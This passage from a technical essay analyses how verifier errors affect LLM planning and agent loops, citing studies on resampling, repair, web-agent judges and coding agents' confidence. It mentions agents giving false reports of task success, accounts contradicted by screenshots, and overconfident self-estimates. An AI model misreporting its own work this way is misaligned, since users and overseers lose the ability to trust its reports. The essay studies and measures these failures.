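| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5, formal check | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 0.7% |

The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated from its other figures. Both models did better when they judged the plans directly. When judging directly, GPT-5 made almost no errors of either kind, even at its low reasoning setting, and the formal check took it three times as long. GPT-4o was strict when it judged directly, rejecting about a third of the valid plans. With the formal check, its discrimination fell from 65 points to 6, so the verdicts were hardly better than chance even though the checking program was sound.

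The table leaves out the "no verdict" cases, most of which came from translations that NuSMV could not read. This makes the formal route look more accurate than it was. If both methods judged the same plans, of which about 58% were valid, counting GPT-5's "no verdict" cases as rejections lowers its recall from 93% to 87% and leaves its precision unchanged. Counting them as acceptances keeps recall at about 94% but raises the false-positive rate to 8% and lowers precision to 94%. For GPT-4o, counting them as rejections lowers recall to 29%, only slightly above its false-positive rate of 27%.

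GPT-5's near-perfect direct score leaves little for a formal check to improve on this test. But PlanBench is public, so GPT-5 may have seen similar problems in training. The test also does not show how GPT-5 would do on much longer plans, where a program's ability to track states without errors would matter more.

### A sound check of the wrong plan

Translation can introduce an error that direct judgement does not, because the program may correctly check something other than the original plan. For example, if the translation of "pick up x" in the blocks problem left out only the precondition that x is clear, the first ten steps of the model's failed twelve-step plan would pass. Step 9 picks up b2 even though b3 is on top of it and b5 is on b3, and step 10 stacks b2 on b5. In the formal model, b2 is now on b5, b5 on b3 and b3 on b2, forming a circular tower with nothing underneath. All three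 parts of the goal hold, so VAL would accept the plan.

A different translation error would cause a false negative. If the translation left out the fact that b3 starts on the table, VAL would treat that fact as false and reject the valid six-step plan at the step that picks up b3.

A planning program can expose the second slip, because no plan could then reach the goal. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, describe a similar case in Logistics, where a translation omitted a connection between two locations and no truck could move. They used the planner's error messages to prompt the model for a small correction. But the planner would not report an error for a missing precondition, because that only makes the problem easier to solve.

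Errors of meaning can be far more common than errors of syntax. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B translated solvable planning problems into PDDL. Before the model was trained on correct translations, 76.3% of its problem descriptions followed PDDL's rules, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of these. Training raised the solvable share to 80.1%, though a solvable description may still describe the wrong problem. Repairs based on the planner's messages added less than one percentage point.

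Ramani and colleagues saw this with GPT-5. Some of its translations passed the model checker without fully reflecting the plan's intent. If the original plan was valid, scoring only the final verdict would not reveal such a mistake.

As a safeguard, a person can write and check the rules of the domain once, so that the model translates only the individual problem and plan. They can also test the translation on plans whose validity is already known. The ten-step plan would expose the missing precondition, and the six-step plan would expose the missing fact. Yin and colleagues recommend both kinds of test for checking programs, each derived from the task's written requirements.

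## What each error costs in a loop that resamples or repairs

A false positive ends the search with a bad plan, while a false negative keeps the search going after it has found a good one. After a false negative, a resampling loop throws away the good plan and draws another, which mainly wastes time. A repair loop instead prompts the generator to change the good plan, which may ruin it.

### Resampling until a plan passes

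Suppose a generator draws independent plans for a single problem. With p, t and f standing for the base rate, recall and false-positive rate as before, the verifier accepts the next plan with probability

s = pt + (1 − p)f,

so the loop needs 1/s attempts on average. To end on a valid plan at attempt k, it must reject k − 1 plans and then accept a valid one, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹pt. Adding these up for a limit of N attempts gives

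chance of ending on a valid plan = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything within N attempts. It approaches 1 as N grows, leaving pt/s, the verifier's precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit and average number of attempts. Iyengar proves the finite formula for an equivalent system that draws all N candidates at once and picks at random among those accepted.

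Precision depends on the verifier only through t/f, so a verifier that accepted half as many valid plans and half as many invalid ones would reach the same limit in twice as many attempts. In a resampling loop, more attempts can therefore make up for a strict verifier's false negatives, but not for false positives.

Take two invented verifiers and a generator whose plans are valid 70% of the time. The lenient verifier has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The strict one has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives the chance of ending with an accepted, valid plan:

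| Attempts allowed | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 42% |
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% |
| 5 | 88% | 91% |
| No limit | 88% | 97% |

The strict verifier does better only from the fifth attempt on. Without a limit, it needs 2.3 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 for the lenient one, a small increase for cutting the share of bad results from 12% to 3%. Its discrimination is lower, at 55 points compared with 68, but the benefit of filtering is proportional to (t − f)/s, as in the formula for verifier gain and an equivalent one from Mukherjee and colleagues. The strict verifier's much smaller s more than offsets its lower t − f.

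With a single attempt, either verifier does worse than none. Without a verifier, 70% of plans are valid, but each verifier rejects some of those valid plans and leaves the user with nothing. Iyengar found the same effect in data from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that agents try to fix. When an agent made only one attempt, discarding patches that a language model rated below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

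A loop can avoid this loss by submitting its last plan even if the verifier rejected it. Lu and colleagues did this when they tested how well verifier gain predicts the benefit of resampling. They ran loops of up to ten attempts with 144 solver-verifier pairs. The prediction was considerably better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, since the formula describes the limit as the number of attempts grows.

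### Hard problems and the ceiling on accuracy

The formula applies to one problem at a time. In practice p varies between problems, which makes resampling less effective than the average p suggests. On an easy problem, the loop soon accepts a plan that is probably valid. On a hard one, most plans are invalid, and the loop continues until the verifier accepts either a rare valid plan or an invalid one. If the generator can never solve the problem, the loop will almost certainly end in a false positive eventually.

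*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes this with a mathematical model of two kinds of task. The values come from programs that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, wrote for HumanEval's programming problems. In this setup, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model solves these 87% of the time and the rest only 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones.

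Working through these values shows how the runs change as the loop continues:

| Attempt | Runs still going | Share of those runs on hard tasks | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 38% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, but its acceptances become less trustworthy because almost all the easy tasks leave the loop at the first or second attempt. By the fourth attempt, nearly every remaining task is hard, and most of the programs the verifier accepts are wrong.

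With unlimited attempts, 96% of the results on easy tasks and 37% of those on hard tasks are correct. Overall, 72% are correct, compared with 56% without a verifier. The verifier's precision on a single round of programs from all the tasks is 84%. Using that figure to predict the loop's accuracy would give an estimate 12 points too high, because hard tasks produce few of the acceptances in the first round but 42% of the final results.

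The generator's average accuracy can also mislead. Iyengar notes that Llama 3 8B solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A verifier with any false positives would eventually accept wrong answers to many of those 44.

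Stroebl and colleagues looked for this ceiling in two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For several models, passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have let those models catch up with it.

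This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that HumanEval's tests pass a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak model's. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision, while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f. A stronger model can have a higher f and still have better precision because it writes so few wrong programs.

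The ceiling comes largely from problems whose tests are poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was greater on these problems. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling. The experiments used a verifier with almost no false negatives, because the researchers excluded problems on which the original tests rejected programs that passed the larger set of tests.

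### When to stop drawing

Allowing more attempts never lowers the chance of ending on a valid plan, but it raises the chance of ending on an invalid one, because some runs that would have ended with no plan now end with a false positive. If a bad plan is worse than no plan, the loop should eventually stop without returning a plan.

Suppose a valid result is worth 1, a false positive is worth −c, and returning nothing is worth 0. Another attempt is worth making only if an acceptance at that attempt would be correct with a probability above c/(1 + c). In the two-task model, this threshold is 50% when c = 1, so the loop should stop after two attempts. When c = 2, the threshold is 67% and one attempt is best. When c = 10, it is 91%, and even the first attempt is not worth making.

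Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly, by drawing programs in random order from each model's 200 samples. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Code Llama. They did not count computing time, so the limit came only from the growing risk of a bad result. With smaller penalties, the best number of attempts varied widely between models, and they could not explain why.

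A stricter threshold raises the limit on accuracy, whereas stopping early keeps the loop from reaching that limit. For the earlier verifier that scores plans from 1 to 5, moving the threshold from 3 to 5 raises precision from 68% to 93%, but also raises the average number of attempts from 1.8 to 3.9. Dorner and colleagues show that, as the threshold rises, the limit depends on t/f among the highest-scoring answers. If some valid answers score higher than every invalid one, a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy. If the highest-scoring invalid answers score as high as the best valid ones, accuracy levels off below 100%.

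A user therefore learns little about the ceiling from a few attempts at a lenient threshold. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can have identical results up to any given budget, after which one improves no further and the other becomes perfect. They also found a milder version of this in experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well when the loop drew few answers, but the larger one was clearly better when the loop drew more.

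Measuring the error rates may still make it possible to forecast the ceiling. Iyengar used 32 samples per problem to predict the results with 8,192. With a simulated verifier, the formula was off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a curve fitted to the early results. With real tests on programming problems, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with errors of 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the curve over several sample sizes.

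### A rejected plan goes back for repair

In a repair loop, the next plan is a revision of the last one, so the loop has two more ways to go right or wrong. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, add two probabilities to the verifier's two error rates, which gives a model with four parameters:

- the chance a that a repair turns an invalid plan into a valid one
- the chance b that a repair turns a valid plan into an invalid one

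Suppose first that the loop repairs every plan and ignores the verdicts. If a share q of the plans are valid before a round, the share afterwards is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Suppose a fraction q of plans are valid, and each round of unconditional repair fixes a fraction a of the invalid plans and breaks a fraction b of the valid ones. The valid fraction stays the same when the plans broken, qb, equal the plans fixed, (1 − q)a, which happens at q = a/(a + b). Each round multiplies the distance from this balance point by 1 − a − b. With a = 30% and b = 20%, the balance point is 60% and the distance halves every round. A generator that starts with 70% valid plans falls to 65%, then 62.5%, then about 61%, while one that starts at 40% rises towards 60%. With the same a and b, unconditional repair therefore helps a generator that starts below the balance point but harms one that starts above it.

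Verdicts can protect good plans from repair. Suppose the loop repairs a plan once if the verifier rejects it, then submits the result without another check. For every 100 plans, 70 of them valid at the start, the two invented verifiers give these results:

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans accepted | 68.6 | 42.0 |
| Valid plans rejected that survive repair | 1.1 | 22.4 |
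| Invalid plans rejected and fixed | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Valid at the end | 76.0 | 73.0 |

With resampling, the strict verifier reached 97% and the lenient one 88%, but with one repair the lenient verifier is slightly ahead. The strict verifier sends more bad plans for repair, so two more get fixed. But it also sends 28 good plans, and repair spoils 5.6 of them, while the lenient verifier sends only 1.4 good plans.

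The net effect of one such repair is

(1 − p)(1 − f)a − p(1 − t)b.

In this example, each percentage point of false-positive rate lowers final validity by (1 − p)a = 0.09 points, and each point of false-negative rate lowers it by pb = 0.14. False negatives lower validity more when most plans start out valid or when the repairer often damages valid plans.

Only 6% of the plans the lenient verifier rejects are valid, so its rejections are strong evidence of a fault. The strict verifier's rejections are much weaker evidence, because 50% of the plans it rejects are valid. Repairing a rejected plan is worthwhile on average only if its chance of being valid is below a/(a + b). That threshold is 60% here, so repair is worthwhile with both verifiers, though only narrowly with the strict one. If b were 40% instead of 20%, the threshold would fall to 43%, and a user would do better to ignore the strict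 verifier's rejections and keep every first plan.

### The repairer matters as much as the verifier

Wu and colleagues estimated a and b in eight settings. Three of them show how much the comparison depends on the repairer. In the "favourable" setting, the small model Qwen2.5-3B repaired its own answers to GSM8K problems. In the "stress" setting, the researchers used the same model but sabotaged its repairs, as described below. The third setting used a larger model trained for mathematics and problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The next table combines the measured values of a and b with the two invented verifiers and a starting validity of 70%. Its last two columns describe a loop that checks each repaired plan and keeps repairing until the verifier accepts.

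| Repairer | a | b | One repair: lenient | One repair: strict | Until accepted: lenient | Until accepted: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 20% | 76% | 73% | 82% | 94% |
| Favourable | 42.3% | 2.0% | 79% | 81% | 85% | 97% |
| Stress | 32.0% | 78.6% | 76% | 57% | 82% | 89% |
| MATH-500 | 2.0% | 61.7% | 70% | 53% | 70% | 60% |

After one repair, the strict verifier does better only with the favourable repairer, which almost never spoils a good plan. With these two verifiers, the strict one does better only when a is more than about 3.5 times b.

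If the loop runs until the verifier accepts a plan, the strict verifier does better in three of the four rows. It may reject a good plan that the repairer then spoils, but it is unlikely to accept the spoiled version, and a later repair can restore it. The loop then behaves much like resampling. This fails on MATH-500 because repairs almost never succeed, so a spoiled plan usually stays invalid until the verifier accepts it by mistake.

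Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm therefore depends on whether the loop checks the repaired plan, how many rounds it allows and how good the repairer is. The last two columns are also optimistic, because they assume that the tenth repair is as likely to succeed as the first, while errors that survive several repairs are probably harder to fix. In the favourable setting, repairs fixed 41.5% of invalid answers in the first round and 3.2% in the fifth.

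### Five forced repairs and a stopping rule

The main experiment used 500 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the answers, judged them with eight separate votes per round, and repaired them up to five times. To stress the loop, the researchers changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem but not the verifier's. They also made the repairer's word choice more random. A repairer that followed its instructions perfectly would often have produced a convincing answer to the wrong problem.

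| Policy | Valid final answers | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until more than half the votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Repair until at least seven of the eight votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always repair once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues' stopping rule | 72.2% | 0.72 |

Their stopping rule applies the balance point to each answer. It takes the generator's usual accuracy as the starting probability that the answer is valid, then updates that probability using the number of accepting votes. It triggers a repair only if the result is below a/(a + b), which is 29% in the stress setting. Leaving an answer alone there can therefore be better even when it is more likely wrong than right. The researchers estimated a and b from up to 300 repairs for which they knew whether the answer was valid before and after, so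 the method needs some access to a reliable check.

The rule's lead of 60.6 points over five forced repairs reflects the weakness of forced repair more than the strength of the rule. It is odd to repair an answer that has already passed when the repairer has been given the wrong problem. The rule scored 72.2%, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary loop that stopped at a majority vote. Its 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be chance. When the researchers gave the rule the true error rates instead of estimates, it scored only 69.4%, so some of its original score may be luck.

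The comparison between the two voting thresholds is more useful. Requiring seven votes instead of five, a stricter standard, lowered the result by almost 13 points. The constant-rate model had predicted that a strict verifier would raise the result in the stress setting if the loop ran until an acceptance. Here the loop was limited to five repairs, and its repairs seem to have become less effective than the model assumes. The model puts the balance point at 29%, so validity should have stayed near that level after the first forced repair, but it fell to 12.2% after three repairs and 11.6% after five. In the favourable setting, the model predicts 94% after five forced repairs, but validity rose only from 74.0% without repair to 87.5%.

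A verifier can protect good answers only if the loop stops when it accepts one. Forced repair changes every answer whatever the verdict, so even a good verifier does not make it safe. With a verifier trained to grade mathematical steps, whose discrimination on GSM8K was about 80 points, five forced repairs still reduced validity from 72.7% to 9.7%.

### Rising acceptance, falling validity

A developer who cannot measure validity may track the acceptance rate instead. The acceptance rate is f + (t − f)q, so if t and f stay fixed and t is larger than f, it rises and falls with validity. Acceptance can rise while validity falls only if the verifier's error rates change between rounds, usually because the repaired plans contain faults that are harder to detect. Suppose 70% of the original plans are valid, but only 60% of the repaired plans are. If the lenient verifier's false-positive rate rises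 from 30% on the original plans to 60% on the repaired ones, its acceptance rate rises from 78% to 83%.

Wu and colleagues trace how this happened to a single answer. The problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes, and the model correctly calculated $75 for 150 minutes. The answer got four of the eight votes, one short of a majority. The repairer's copy of the problem had "17 minutes" instead of 10, so the repairer changed the answer to $40. The wrong answer got six votes, and the loop submitted it. In the main stress experiment, a repair made a correct answer incorrect at some point in 55% of the problems. A majority voted to accept 24% of these damaging repairs.

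A resampling loop is less exposed to this problem because one bad draw doesn't affect the next. In another experiment, the researchers cut the first answers short, which left only 45% of them valid. Two rounds of repair completed many of the unfinished answers and raised validity to 87%. The researchers then began altering the repairer's copy of the problem, and by the sixth round validity had fallen to 12%. Independent draws with the same length limit stayed between 47% and 85%. The researchers' stopping rule scored 69%, below the 87% reached after the second round, because it used values of a and b from the first repair, before the problem was altered.

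### When the verdicts carry almost no information

The stopping rule also needs estimates of t and f, which it gets without labels by looking for two groups of answers that receive different numbers of accepting votes. This method fails if valid and invalid answers receive similar numbers. With Llama 3 8B as both generator and verifier, discrimination was only 3 points. The verifier rejected 61% of valid answers, but the method estimated 8%. The rule would therefore have treated ordinary rejections of valid answers as strong evidence against them. It triggered too many repairs, and validity fell from 80.3% to 22.3%.

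Wu and colleagues propose a cruder rule for such cases. The loop keeps its current best answer unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. With Llama, this gave 79.3%, almost the same as making no repairs. Across seven settings, the rule never fell more than 2 points below the result without repair. Because the rule is cautious, it did worse than five forced repairs in the favourable setting, reaching 81.0% compared with 87.5%.

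These experiments show that repair can do serious damage, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the tasks were mathematics, short programs and tool calls. Four of the eight settings used deliberately altered problems. In one of the other four, a series of tool calls, repairs changed very little in either direction, with a and b both below 5%.

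For classical plans, a and b seem to be unknown, although they would be easy to measure by running VAL on each plan before and after a repair and counting the changes. Revision fixed most of the invalid plans in Bohnet and colleagues' satellite problems, which suggests that a can be high in planning. But so few plans were valid at the start that these results give almost no evidence about b. Measuring b requires a generator that is already fairly good and a loop that sometimes asks it to repair a valid plan.

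## Self-evaluation in agents that act

Agents carry out their own plans by editing files, placing orders or moving objects, so their errors in judging those plans can do harm. They can also see the results of their actions, which a verifier that only reads the plan cannot.

### Three points at which an agent judges itself

| When | Question | A false positive leads to | A false negative leads to |
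|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Is this plan sound? | a harmful or irreversible act | a wasted good plan, or a needless call for help |
| During the task | Did that step work? | later steps that build on the error | repeating or undoing a step that had worked |
| At the end | Is the task done? | a false report of success | more work on a finished job, which may undo it |

Carrying out a plan exposes some faults that checking it beforehand misses. If an agent wrongly accepted the twelve-step blocks plan from earlier, it would discover the fault at step 9, when the hand could not pick up b2. It would already have made eight moves. It could undo those, but it could not undo an action such as sending an email. If every action in a plan is possible but the plan misses the goal, the agent will complete it without interruption, and only a check of the final state can catch the fault.

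### A cost rule for acting

Suppose that a valid action is worth B, an invalid one costs C, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the action is valid with probability q, its expected value is qB − (1 − q)C. This is positive when

q > C/(B + C).

The stopping rule for resampling loops in the previous section was the same rule with B set to 1.

Suppose an agent could tidy a folder that has a backup. Success saves the user 10 minutes, and restoring the folder after a mistake takes 2 minutes. The agent should act if its chance of being right is above 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. If the agent could instead delete records that have no backup, where success also saves 10 minutes but a mistake loses 10,000 minutes of work, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

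The verifier from the earlier examples has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If 80% of proposed actions are valid, then 93% of the actions it accepts are valid, as are 22% of those it rejects. Its verdict can therefore change the decision only when the threshold for acting lies between 22% and 93%. The threshold is 17% for the folder, so the agent should act even if the verifier rejects the action. It is 99.9% for the records, so the agent should not delete them even if the verifier accepts. With the same recall, the verifier would need a false-positive rate below about 0.4% for its acceptance to justify deleting the records.

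Asking a person is often better than acting or giving up. If the person always judges correctly and asking takes time h, asking beats acting whenever (1 − q)C is greater than h. For an accepted deletion, the expected loss from a mistake is about 730 minutes, so a two-minute question is well worth asking, even though the person will approve the deletion 93% of the time.

The reversibility of an action also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose a mistake in the folder wastes 2 minutes if the agent catches it at the end, but 100 minutes if the user finds it weeks later. If the agent's final check misses 30% of mistakes, the average loss is 31 minutes, and the threshold for acting rises from 17% to 76%. An agent should therefore be more cautious about acting when its final check is prone to false positives.

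### Before acting: household plans

A robot's plan can fail for reasons that its list of actions does not show. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of pouring water into an upside-down glass. A language model may be able to recognize this as a mistake, but a plan that lists only "pour water" does not show that the glass is upside down.

Hariharan and colleagues tested how well language models find faults in household plans. They used 100 episodes from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people performed by controlling a simulated robot. The models saw the goal and the list of actions, but had no images or access to the simulator. They flagged steps to remove and places where a step was missing. Human annotators had marked the real faults.

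The table converts the study's single-check results, which count a detected fault as a positive, to the convention used here. The paper does not report the share of steps that were faulty, so the last column is based on an assumed share of one in five.

| Judge | Faults missed (false-positive rate) | Flags that were right | Good steps flagged (false-negative rate, assuming one fault in five steps) |
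|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20% | 93% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26% | 90% | 2.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26% | 85% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Simple rules | 78% | 71% | 2.2% |

On that assumption, all four language models show the familiar pattern of high recall and many more false positives than false negatives. If half the steps were faulty, the rates in the last column would be four times as high, but still well below the false-positive rates.

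These are rates per fault, and a plan can contain several. If a plan had three faults and o4-mini missed each one independently 20% of the time, it would miss at least one in 49% of cases. After repeated checking and revision, with each model revising the plans itself, the share of faults missed fell to 12% for o4-mini and 11% for Gemini but stayed at 32% for DeepSeek-R1. The loop stopped when the judge had no more objections, which happened within three rounds for 96.5% of the plans, but some of those plans still had faults.

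The study provides limited evidence about self-evaluation because the models were checking plans that people had produced, and because many of the faults were redundant steps, which waste time but need not make a plan invalid. A false negative, where the judge rejects a step the plan needs, could do more harm than leaving in a redundant one. In one episode, the judge flagged picking up a plate for the second time as redundant when the task required it, and removing that step could break a plan that worked.

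### Before acting: a robot arm that imagines the result

A verifier can check a plan by predicting what the scene will look like afterwards, instead of reading the plan itself. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) does this for a small robot arm that moves coloured blocks. GPT-4o proposes three plans. A neural network called a "world model" predicts how each plan would change the scene, and a second network, the critic, checks whether the predicted result meets the goal. If the critic accepts none of the plans after two rounds of replanning, the arm carries out the best one anyway.

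Verify2Act compares its own world model with an earlier one, RLA-WM, over 60 runs each. With RLA-WM, the arm carried out 38% of its plans without the critic's approval. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for plans the critic had approved. With Verify2Act's own world model, the critic approved every plan the arm carried out, so the same comparison isn't possible.

The 8-point gap is about two runs and could easily be chance. Success was also a poor test of the critic. With RLA-WM, 95% of the plans carried out were correct, and 20 of the 23 failures happened because the arm fumbled a grasp or a placement, which a check of the plan could hardly predict. Eze and Crick ran a fairer test on 42 real scenes, asking each system to rank all the possible plans. Verify2Act ranked a correct plan first in 97.6% of the scenes and RLA-WM in 71.4%, compared with about 6% by chance. When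 the systems worked from the raw camera image, these figures fell to 71.4% and 23.8%. RLA-WM's verdicts were therefore informative about the plans, though less so than Verify2Act's.

In its main result, Verify2Act succeeded in 83% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o alone. But GPT-4o alone proposed only four wrong plans in 60 runs, so catching all of them could have added at most 7 points. The other 23 points or so came from fewer failures in carrying out the plans, although both systems used the same movement skills. The checks may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or this part of the difference may have been due to chance.

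### During the task: how errors compound

Long tasks often run in stages, with each stage working from the accepted output of the one before. Suppose that there are five stages and that 93% of the accepted outputs at each are valid, as for the verifier above. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are valid is

0.93⁵ ≈ 70%.

With ten stages, it is 48%. To get back to 93% over five stages, the precision at each stage would have to be 98.6%.

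The calculation is exact, without assuming independence, if the 93% is each stage's precision when all earlier stages were right. A precision averaged over all runs can give a different answer, because errors may cluster. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and at each stage 48% of accepted outputs are valid on hard tasks and 98% on the rest. The average is still 93%, but all five outputs are valid in 82% of runs instead of 70%, because the errors fall mostly on the same few tasks. In general, if five stages average 93%, the share of runs with all five outputs valid can be anywhere from 65%, if no run contains two errors, to 93%, if every run with an error has one at every stage.

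Clustering of this kind helps, but correlation between checks does harm. Suppose that the verifier also checks the finished result. If this check is independent of the earlier ones, the verifier accepts 30% of the bad results, and 88% of the results it accepts are valid. But the verifier has already missed the errors in these bad results once, at an earlier stage. If it misses them again in 90% of the bad results, only 71% of accepted results are valid, compared with 70% before the final check.

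### During the task: general and specific checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared two ways of checking work between stages in a system where GPT-4.1 divided a task into subtasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried them out. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged each output against the subtask's instructions. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote specific checks for each subtask in advance, as short Python tests or written criteria, and an output that failed any check was rejected. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts at a rejected subtask before GPT-4.1 made a new plan.

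On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, the general verifier produced false positives on 71.6% of tasks and no false negatives. The system solved the other 28.4%, so the verifier must have accepted every final result. The same system without a verifier also solved 28.4%, so the verifier did not help. With specific checks, the system solved 40.5%, with false positives on 23.0% of all tasks and false negatives on 21.6%. The checks therefore accepted 39% of the wrong final results and only 47% of the right ones.

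The specific checks look better at catching errors on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, where they reduced false positives from 12.8% of tasks to 6.4%. But only 6.4% of the final answers were wrong, so the system had accepted every one of them. As in GPT-4's planning loop, the figures cover only the last verdict on each task. The specific checks helped by leading to more right answers, and the final verdicts were no better at spotting the wrong ones. (Some of the paper's figures do not fit together. For HumanEval, it gives the general verifier more false positives than there were wrong answers.)

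One algebra problem shows how an error travels from stage to stage. The task was to find a value of x that never solves

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. The first stage rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction. The second found that the denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and gave both as answers. In both versions of the system, the check at this stage accepted them. But when x is −2 the numerator is zero too, and the equation holds for every a, so only 2 is right.

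The general verifier accepted the wrong answer again at the last stage. The specific check substituted each value into the original equation, which exposed the mistake, and the next attempt gave the right answer. The check worked because it did not rely on the previous stage's conclusion.

### At the end: is the task done?

Web agents click through sites to find information, fill in forms or buy things. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a run succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by four agents. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. For every 100 successful runs, it accepted 83, along with 36 failed runs. The rule-based programs that normally score these tasks accepted only 56 of every 100 successful runs, along with 11 failed ones.

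Newer judges do better, but some of the apparent progress comes from judges being stricter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges with human labels on 140 web runs. It tests two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with both the original language model and the newer GPT-5.2. The third judge is the paper's own "Universal Verifier".

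| Judge | Language model | Recall | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 46 points |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 45 points |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 36 points |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 67 points |

The newer model made WebJudge reject more runs, both successful and failed. Under the bell-curve model from earlier, its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed, rising from 1.2 to 1.3. The Universal Verifier also used GPT-5.2 and did much better, so the difference must come from its method. It writes a list of success criteria before it receives the run, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshot. A separate step checks for unrequested side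 effects, such as buying a warranty with a product. On a second set of 106 runs, the verifier's false-positive rate was 8%.

A lenient judge inflates an agent's reported success rate. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% under the original judge and 71.0% under the Universal Verifier.

Many papers report only how often a judge agrees with people, which doesn't show whether its errors are false positives or false negatives. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced WebJudge, reports that the judge, running on o4-mini, agrees with people 85.7% of the time on average. Rosset and colleagues measured 72% and 64% agreement for the same judge on their two sets. Separate figures for each type of error can also mislead when they are shares of all runs. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 4.7% false positives and 9.3% false negatives for its judge, as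 shares of all 150 runs. If a third of the runs had succeeded, the judge would have accepted 7% of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes.

Human labels are not fully reliable here either. When annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful and considered 8 to be failures. Whether a web task counts as done depends partly on what the user would have accepted.

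### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent tried to solve each task, while other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success before it started, while it worked and after it finished. The estimating agents could read the code but not run it.

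| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work was finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Confidence estimates fell as the work went on, but were much higher for the finished patch. They fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline was not a useful warning. A user who stopped every run that fell below some level of confidence would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

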